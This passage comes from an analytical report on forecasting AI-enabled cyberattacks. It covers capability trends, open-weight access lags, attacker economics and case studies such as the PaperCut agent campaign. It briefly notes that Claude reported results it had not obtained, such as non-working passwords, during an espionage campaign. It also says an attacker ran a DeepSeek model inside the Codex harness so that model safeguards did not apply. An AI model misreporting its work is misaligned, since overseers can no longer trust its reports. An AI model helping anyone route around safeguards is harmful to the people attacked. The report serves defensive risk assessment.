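A fitted curve rises smoothly, but the best available horizon stays the same between model releases and can then jump by several doublings in a day. A change in how developers train models can also make the older part of the trend misleading. Someone forecasting cyber capability in 2024 from Lyptus's long-run rate would have expected the horizon to double every 9.8 months, but it soon began doubling nearly twice as fast.

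Capability can also jump between checkpoints of the same model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave to outside organisations in April was much stronger. Some people who doubted that Mythos was an advance had been looking at results for the early version.

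A model's horizon depends heavily on its token budget. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% cyber horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. That increase is 1.8 doublings, which would take ten months of new models at Lyptus's recent rate. An attacker could get the same improvement immediately by paying for five times as many tokens.

AISI's cap holds the token budget constant, so larger budgets can't explain why Mythos Preview beat the projection. But the capped trend is a poor forecast of what a well-funded attacker could achieve, because such an attacker could use more tokens. Without the cap, AISI found success rates so high that it could not calculate a horizon. Recent models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so capability without the cap may be rising faster than the capped trend.

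Better tools have a similar effect. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes experiments with capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Novices and technically skilled people had great difficulty with the harder challenges, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People without cyber expertise can now solve all of them using agents that run commands themselves. These agents also use better models than the chatbots did, so tools account for only part of the improvement.

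Even a change of testing software can affect a model's measured time horizon. When METR switched systems for running agents, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks dropped from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. GPT-4o and o3 both did significantly better with the old system, while the differences for three other models could have been due to chance.

The tests become less informative as models improve. The longest task in AISI's cyber set takes 12 hours, and METR considers its own estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five have measured human times. A few tasks can therefore change the result considerably. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the model happened to be good at a handful of them.

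Uncertainty about task lengths also makes projection harder. METR estimates that four out of five times recorded by individual people are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four out of five researcher estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are especially likely to have been overestimated, so a model that solves them may have a shorter time horizon than it appears to. Running out of hard tasks can also hide progress, because two models that solve every task look equally capable even if one is a year ahead.

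### Was Mythos exaggerated?

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos Preview sound impressive, and some critics thought the company had overstated the model's abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Because the index includes newer, harder tests, it can still separate models that score near the maximum on the older ones.

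On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index mostly measures skill at developing exploits for known flaws, and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill.

The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Users elsewhere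 reported few false alarms, and Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage may be that it checks and ranks flaws better.

The seven-month lead is a more useful measure of forecasting error than the 16-month miss of the faster projection from Sonnet 4.5, because Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with the trend for the whole field rather than with one model that trailed the field, and used many more tests than six long tasks. The lead applies to exploit development, so an evaluator can't assume it when forecasting another skill. An attack that depends on finding an unknown flaw may not arrive seven months sooner just because the ability to write the exploit did.

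### Should anyone extrapolate?

The main objection to projecting these trends is that the tasks are much tidier than real attacks. They come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Real intruders have to choose their own targets, work with incomplete information and avoid being noticed. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources and an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. METR also found that models did substantially worse when it judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic check.

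Messiness seems to affect how capable models are more than how fast they improve. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the more and less messy halves of their tasks. If that also holds for hacking, realistic conditions delay reliable performance without preventing it. For example, if a model's horizon on messy attacks is a quarter of its horizon on tidy ones, it would take two doublings, or a little over nine months at AISI's faster rate, to handle messy attacks as long as the tidy ones it handles now. However, none of METR's tasks was as messy as an attack on a guarded company, so the pattern may not extend that far.

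Testing on undefended targets is a more serious problem, because defenders improve too. RAND points out that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. A horizon could double while the success rate against real companies stays the same, if those companies use the same models to find and fix their weaknesses. Results from Zero Energy partly address this objection, since two models solved that better-secured range within eight months of the first completion of The Last Ones, but it had no active defenders either.

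Longer tasks could also be harder than the trend implies. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans should stay the same beyond the lengths already tested. If difficulty rises more steeply for longer tasks, horizons will grow more slowly even if models keep improving at the same rate.

However, when recent forecasts were wrong, they underestimated the pace of progress. AISI shortened its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7, and two models then beat that estimate too. Models in 2024 and 2025 improved faster than METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months implied. Models also solved Zero Energy sooner than the UK government had expected. These cases overlap, because a few models from two companies produced most of the surprises, and they all concern laboratory tests. They are still a good reason to distrust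 a forecast that depends on progress slowing down.

If the best model completes attacks of a given length half the time, an evaluator can estimate that models will complete them 80% of the time roughly 5 to 19 months later. This estimate assumes that the 50% time horizon is three to five times the 80% horizon and that horizons double every 2.9 to 8 months. The delay could be shorter than 5 months because the next release could bring the whole improvement at once, and a larger budget might bring it sooner. The range applies to the best restricted models. AISI finds that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

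## Estimating when attackers will have the capability and want it

The four-to-seven-month figure is an estimate of the access lag for hacking. Developers usually reach a new capability first in a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service, if at all. Attackers get permanent access when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Even then, many attackers may be content with their existing methods, so an evaluator has to estimate demand as well as access.

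### Measuring the access lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as a new open-weight model on the same tests, then counting the time between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, applies this method to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

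AISI is more confident in the four-month result because it has many more short tasks than simulated networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

Epoch AI found a similar lag in October. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This doesn't mean the lag had grown since July, because Epoch AI used different tests. Its cyber index consists mostly of exploit-writing tests, at which open-weight models have been particularly weak.

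Tests of general ability tend to give shorter lags. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) and *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had been released. The lag grows by a day every day until a new release cuts it, so a quoted lag needs the date it was measured.

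| Source | Ability tested | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Cyber | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Emberson | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
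| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 months |

The choice of test questions could explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. The paper suggests this is because developers of open models trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. The private figure could be too high, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

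*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time.

### From a measured lag to a forecast

An evaluator with a new demonstration wants to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, but the published figures show how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open one. *How far behind are open models?* calls the first the forward-looking gap and the second the backward-looking gap. Researchers can measure the backward-looking gap now, but they have to wait to measure the forward-looking one. The average gap leaves out levels that no open model has reached yet, which are unfinished cases, like vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet.

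The two gaps can differ considerably after a sudden advance. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index, so open-weight models that stayed on the old trend would take about seven months longer than usual to match it. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

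As a rough check, adding four to seven months to April suggests that an open-weight model should have matched GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, slightly ahead of that range, but in only one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The 95% intervals for their success rates overlap (2% to 40% for Kimi K3 and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5), and ten attempts each are too few to show whether Kimi K3 had caught up.

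The estimate also depends on the date from which the lag is counted. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the lag is six months from a model's release, defenders have nine months after a demonstration that a company runs internally three months before release, but only three months after one that an evaluator runs three months after release.

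### How Kimi K3's lag varied by task

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two most reliable of them completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

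Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The most serious result is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run code of their choice on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. It still scored 32% overall because the test gives credit for earlier stages of an exploit. By the same interval formula, Kimi K3's true rate of code execution was probably below 9%, so luck can't explain the difference.

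A single access lag for "hacking" would be misleading because the lag depends on the task. About three months after GPT-5.5 came out, an open-weight model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network, but no open-weight model could yet achieve code execution in Chrome.

The zero soon became less reassuring. In October, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, but the updates had not yet reached users. This was a different browser and a different test, so GLM-5.3 might still do badly on ExploitBench. But Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August, within a month of the Kimi K3 assessment, so attackers may have had a model with this ability by then.

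The Decoder suggests that *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs) may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against helping with hacking, so a developer who copied their outputs would collect few good examples of hacking. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is correct, the safeguards on closed models also delay attackers who never use those models.

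### The cost of using a capable model

At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheap enough to run that it could succeed one seventy-first as often as a model that costs $85 per run and still cost the same per success. But on The Last Ones, it made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. If DeepSeek V4-Pro always gets stuck at the same step, more attempts won't help.

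On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro was much cheaper than Opus 4.5, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50. In a similar comparison, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Attackers can therefore save the most money by using cheaper models for the routine parts of an attack, and may pay for a stronger model only where they need one.

Running a large model privately costs far more than renting one, but a hosting company might notice what a renter is doing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives a price of roughly $40,000 for one such processor, so the set would cost about $720,000.

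Attackers who want privacy on a small budget can wait for smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best models from at most a year earlier. For these attackers, the access lag could be up to a year.

### Other routes to access

Attackers can get access to a model without waiting for its weights to be published. They can buy accounts from resellers, use stolen accounts, steal the weights or find a service with weak safeguards. Kimi K3 was available through Moonshot AI from 16 July, 11 days before the deadline for publishing its weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations in the UK AISI / CAISI tests.

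As long as developers keep publishing weights, attackers who can use one of these routes will probably wait no longer than the open-weight lag. Access through someone else's service is less dependable than a downloaded copy, because the company can close an account in the middle of an attack. According to TechInformed, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, which criminals can ignore even if it influences businesses.

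Stealing weights takes more skill. Zhang describes a five-level RAND scale of potential thieves, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies. The second level includes a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend. An evaluator worried about a leading intelligence agency should consider an access lag close to zero, because the agency might steal the model or already have something similar.

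### Why attackers may not want it

Criminals who attack large numbers of computers use very few of the available vulnerabilities. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite research that found web attackers using about 100 out of 50,000. Their explanation is that a new exploit is expensive to develop, while an old one keeps making money as long as enough computers remain unpatched. If a flaw affects a fraction θ of N computers, the number still vulnerable after time t is:

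N × θ × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which owners install patches. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that it can take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable computers. If it takes exactly six months, 32% of the computers are still vulnerable after three months, 10% after six and 1% after a year. An exploit that began with ten million targets would still have 100,000 a year later.

An attacker in this model waits until income from the old exploit has fallen far enough to justify the cost of a new one. Allodi and colleagues predicted that mass attackers would use only one vulnerability per software version, prefer ones that are easy to exploit and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec supported these predictions. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier study of more than a million computers,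 found that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

CrowdStrike found that attacks usually start within 48 hours of a public proof of concept, but it timed the first attack by anyone. Allodi and Massacci's two-year figure is for how long attackers in general kept using an exploit. Both results can be right if a few groups move immediately and most others wait. An evaluator should therefore say whether a forecast is about the first serious use or widespread use.

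The model also applies only to mass attackers. Attackers who go after a few valuable targets can justify developing new exploits for each one. Some ordinary criminals also update their methods quickly, including those who attack chip-and-PIN payment cards.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, apply the economic argument to attacks that need no software flaw. They argue that attackers choose the cheapest reliable path to what they want. A criminal who can already buy a working password would therefore have little interest in cheaper exploits. In the 2025 Verizon figures they cite, attackers got in by abusing credentials in 22% of breaches, by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% and by phishing in 16%.

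Woodward and Rogoyski argue, however, that AI is quickly lowering the cost of each additional sophisticated attack. They cite a British government estimate from March 2026 of about £65 for a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company. AI can now work continuously on tasks that once needed a team of experienced people, and it can run many attempts at once.

Allodi and colleagues' model partly supports this reply, because high development costs are what cause the delay. A simplified calculation shows the effect:

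payback time = cost of switching ÷ extra profit per month

Suppose a new method would earn a criminal group an extra $10,000 a month (these figures are invented). If switching costs $50,000, the group needs five months to recover the money and may decide not to switch. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the group recovers it in about two weeks. But if the new method earns no more than the old one, the group has no financial reason to switch, even if switching is cheap.

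The known AI-assisted attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski review exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Attackers were using AI to do more of what they already did. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise in October 2026, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, but disclosing a vulnerability doesn't show that anyone has exploited it.

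Allodi and Massacci's two-year figure comes from a time when every exploit required skilled human work. It is probably much too long for an AI capability that makes an existing criminal method cheaper, but more plausible for one that would require criminals to find new partners, victims or ways of making money.

### Listing the steps that remain

CSIS describes the path from a capability to a harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are the skills, money, materials and access the actor needs to reach it. Different actors start with different rungs. AI may supply some of the ones an actor lacks, and the evaluator has to identify which are still missing.

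Exploit prices give a rough idea of how far a crude demonstration can be from a usable attack. Pesoli and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which several hundred attempts produced two crude browser exploits for about $4,000, or $2,000 each. The test environment lacked some of the browser's normal protections. In 2024, the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered up to $3 million for a Chrome zero-day. Part of that price is for exclusivity, but much of it is for reliability, avoiding detection and defeating defences that the experiment had removed.

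An evaluator can list the remaining steps by writing out the whole route to the harm and marking what the test supplied, simplified or left out. The table does this for Kimi K3's one complete attack on The Last Ones. The last two columns are judgements about typical groups.

| Remaining step | In the test | Small criminal group | State espionage team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | The testers did this | Can rent computing power | Can run it privately |
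| Get into the network | The model started inside | Must break in or buy access | Has established methods |
| Find a suitable target | A small, weakly defended network | Can choose any weak company | Needs particular organisations, often well defended |
| Avoid detection | No defenders and no penalty for raising alerts | Can move on after a failure | May lose its only chance |
| Benefit from success | The test stopped at the end of the attack | Must extort money or sell data | Must find useful information |

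Criminals already carry out all of these steps without AI. If the model succeeded often enough to be worthwhile, an experienced group could probably start using it within days or weeks. A group with no criminal experience would take longer, even with the same model. The espionage team has more skill and money, but its targets are harder, so the demonstration is weaker evidence about its chances.

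Many developers are vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Magic's policy describes an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who has three months and $1 million of computing. Others use undefined terms such as "low-skilled", and at least three describe no attacker.

Zhang proposes describing each actor by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One example is a group of five criminals who are good with AI and have at least $50,000, but know little about their targets and want results within a week. Another is a lone microbiologist with graduate training, access to a university laboratory and several months, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. The criminals would mainly need information about their targets,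 while the microbiologist would more likely need help with planning. Testers who treated both as "moderately capable" could miss what AI would add for either.

The profile also affects how many attempts a test should allow. Someone with $1,000 can afford 11 runs at $85 each, 21 at $46 or 840 at $1.19. A test of the cheapest model that stops after ten attempts could miss a 1% success rate. At that rate, 840 runs would give this person about eight successes if the attempts were independent.

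Some missing steps delay an actor, while others may stop the actor completely. Hacking happens almost entirely online, so most of its remaining steps take time, money or practice. Biological weapons also require materials and laboratory work, and AI gave novices no significant help with laboratory work in the trial described earlier. CSIS notes that no model can supply enriched uranium, though one might help a state that already has nuclear facilities. If an actor has no realistic way to complete a step, the evaluator should lower the probability that misuse ever happens rather than add a few months to the forecast, which would wrongly imply that the actor will eventually succeed.

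## What happened after earlier AI demonstrations

Some AI capabilities have gone from a published demonstration to regular criminal use, while others have gone years without known misuse. The cases are too few for statistics like those on software vulnerabilities, but they give an idea of how long the delays lasted and what caused them.

### GPT-4 and fifteen known vulnerabilities

The most useful case begins in April 2024, with the GPT-4 agent that exploited 87% of 15 disclosed vulnerabilities. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent consisting of GPT-4 and 91 lines of code. The researchers reproduced flaws in open-source software on isolated computers. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity, and 11 dated from after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not simply have memorised them. For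 each flaw, the agent received a public description, could search the web and had five attempts. The researchers then checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

The 87% figure means that the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once. Only 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the 87% runs from 62% to 96%.

The average attempt cost $3.52, or $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. Price was therefore not an obstacle for attackers, even in 2024.

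The agent was much worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in a third of cases but exploited only one of the 15. Fang and colleagues also tested nine other models, eight of them open-weight, and none exploited any of the flaws.

Later that month, Rohlf (2024) objected in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that the agent may not have worked out any exploits for itself. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were a few lines long, and the vulnerabilities' official records linked to them, so an agent with web search could easily have found them. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one vulnerability, without web access, it failed because it lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompt at OpenAI's request, and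 Rohlf complained that they had released no code or outputs either, so nobody could check how the agent had succeeded.

The same group answered part of this objection in a follow-up paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). They tested teams of agents on 14 real vulnerabilities without describing the flaws to them. The teams did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent designs.

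Later results suggest that the original 15 flaws were unusually easy. On *ExploitGym*, a 2026 benchmark of 898 cases, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). Both models are far more capable than GPT-4, so GPT-4's 87% must have depended heavily on which flaws were chosen.

Rohlf's objection is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 could invent exploits, but a weaker reason to doubt that attackers would find such an agent useful. An attacker with a working exploit need not care whether the agent wrote it or downloaded it. Rohlf accepted that GPT-4 was good at automating existing attacks, but argued that this would not change the balance between attackers and defenders.

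### The first reports of misuse

In mid-September 2025, 17 months after the paper, Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a system in which Claude carried out the individual steps of an attack without direct human involvement. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported results it had not obtained, such as passwords that did not work.

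Criminals had used Claude slightly earlier to break into systems, steal data and extort victims, in a scheme that Anthropic reported in August 2025. The espionage campaign matches Fang and colleagues' demonstration more closely because its agents worked largely on their own.

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had proved very little. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes one, Dan Tentler, who wanted to see logs. Another, Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise, said the campaign didn't "expand the threat model in a meaningful way". Most of the details came only from Anthropic, which was describing its own product.

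In May 2026, 25 months after the paper, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit, which Google believed they had developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password bypass a second login check. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped them in time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably also hindered them.

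Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI because of the style of their code, which included an invented severity score. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Google did not name the model and said only that it did not believe the criminals had used its own Gemini.

Finding an unknown flaw is also a different capability from exploiting a disclosed one. Another case in Google's report matches the 2024 paper more closely. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check published exploits.

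Another attacker tried to leave the whole job to an AI agent and failed. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* summarises a July 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent used a DeepSeek model. The agent accidentally exposed the attacker's files to the internet, which gave investigators an unusually complete record. Unit 42 found that the agent's attempts to exploit targets had failed. The attacker had also set up Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents but did not use them for the attacks. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules.

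### The PaperCut campaign

A month after Unit 42's report, a different attacker succeeded on a large scale. The target was PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printing. Its maker released emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). On 31 August, the attacker, who was probably Russian-speaking, began using AI agents to exploit the same flaws.

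An attacker using AI agents to exploit flaws in PaperCut went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in under four hours. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports at least 440 compromised servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. The agents broke into 11 of those organisations within 26 seconds. More than half of the victims (204) were in education, probably because schools and universities are common PaperCut customers.

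According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, the attacker's agents used a DeepSeek model running in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. Codex served only as the harness, the program that lets a model use tools, so the safeguards built into OpenAI's models did not apply. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so attackers can use them without permission from any company.

The agents were much better at breaking in than at going further. They collected login credentials from 280 victims, but gained full administrative control of the network at only 12 organisations, or 3% of the 395. GreyNoise also found victims in several of the 28 countries that the attacker had told the agents to avoid, including Russia and China. The victim counts exclude failed attempts, so they don't give a success rate. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to sell the access or use it.

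The PaperCut case closely matches the 2024 demonstration, because AI agents exploited disclosed flaws in both. It came about 28 months later. Limited access to GPT-4 explains little of that delay, since OpenAI was already selling the model to the public in April 2024, although it could monitor and ban its customers. Attackers had probably been waiting for models that could manage many attacks without supervision, or for tools that made this easier to set up.

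The campaign also shows how an unreliable agent can produce a reliable attack. The attacker first developed the exploits in a private laboratory with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut, where failures have few consequences and alert nobody. At GPT-4's 40% success rate, five attempts would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one working exploit, if the attempts were independent. The attacker can then use the same exploit on hundreds of targets. An evaluator who sees a low success rate should therefore ask whether attackers need a new success for every victim or only one for each flaw.

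### How late the evidence arrives

One large campaign doesn't show that misuse is routine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided better evidence of a general change, but that evidence came late.

On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but that there was no visible sign yet of a comparable rise in attacks. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, which covered the 3 November launch of the NCSC's annual review, Martin (2026) again noted that experts had not observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discovered flaws.

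But three weeks later, on 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If the rise began in September, it had been under way for five to nine weeks when the annual review came out.

The November statements do not strictly contradict each other. The earlier one was about exploitation in general, and the later one was about attacks that used AI, which could have replaced manual attacks. The annual review, which includes the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), also covered only the year to 31 August, the day the PaperCut campaign began. Some of the lag may therefore have been slow publication rather than slow detection, but either would have misled an outside forecaster equally.

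The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. The agency thought attacks had become faster and cheaper mainly because attackers could combine ready-made hacking programs, designed for authorised testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

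Rohlf was therefore right that AI would mainly automate existing methods, but the automation had enough effect for a national agency to notice it across several sectors. PaperCut and the attacks that followed used familiar weaknesses, and people still directed them, so they don't contradict the NCSC's earlier forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

The NCSC also described the attacks as noisy and easy to detect. Attacks that are harder to detect could take much longer to appear in public statements.

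An evaluator can allow for the delay before misuse becomes public by ending each observation period before the present. If misuse usually takes three months to become public, a twelve-month-old demonstration with no reported misuse should count as nine months without misuse. On 3 November, the evidence supported a statement about late summer, but not about that day.

### PromptLock, a false alarm

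Forecasters can also count misuse too early. In November 2026, Laurente-Ticong reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had uncovered an AI framework designed to generate exploits from patches. Finding such a tool doesn't prove that anyone has used it in an attack.

People can easily confuse a demonstration with a real threat, as happened with PromptLock. In August 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, meaning software that locks or steals files so that criminals can demand payment. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files. ESET cautioned that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work and said it had not seen the software used in a real attack, but some news reports presented it as a new criminal weapon.

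Researchers at New York University then identified PromptLock as their own academic prototype, which they had uploaded to VirusTotal during testing. ESET corrected its account in early September.

Recording PromptLock as the first misuse of AI ransomware would repeat Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's early mistake of counting published exploits as attacks. The time from demonstration to misuse would appear to be zero, because both dates would refer to the same event. The prototype belongs on a list of cases as a demonstration with no known misuse.

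### Voice cloning

Voice cloning has a longer history than AI hacking. In November 2016, Adobe demonstrated VoCo, a program that could make a recorded voice say new words, working from about 20 minutes of sample speech. In April 2017, Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, presented imitations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump and said that one minute of speech was enough.

In the first widely reported fraud, in March 2019, criminals imitated the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of the company's British subsidiary to transfer €220,000. Shevlane and Dafoe appear to have used this case as an example of a weakness that no software update can fix. The fraud came 28 months after Adobe's demonstration and 23 months after Lyrebird's, which is arguably the better starting point because Adobe never released VoCo.

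The evidence for this first case is thin. The victim's insurer described the fraud to *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported it in August 2019, five months after it happened. No recording is public, so outsiders can't rule out a talented human impersonator. In another fraud involving a cloned voice, criminals stole about $35 million in early 2020, but the case became public only in October 2021.

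Voice cloning took much longer to become a common criminal tool. In March 2023, more than six years after Adobe's demonstration and four years after the first reported fraud, the US Federal Trade Commission warned the public about scammers who cloned the voices of people's relatives. By then, cheap online services could produce convincing copies from short recordings. The warning is only a rough marker of routine use, because the agency did not publish a count of cases with it.

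### Demonstrations with no known misuse

In July 2017, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*. They altered a stop sign so that an image classifier, a program that identifies what is in a picture, labeled it a speed limit sign. The classifier was wrong on every laboratory image and about 85% of video frames from a moving car. More than nine years later, there is no publicly documented case of anyone causing a crash this way.

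One possible explanation is that the researchers had attacked a classifier they had trained themselves, not one from a real car. But this kind of attack could work on at least some cars. In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee got a 2016 Tesla to read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph and begin accelerating.

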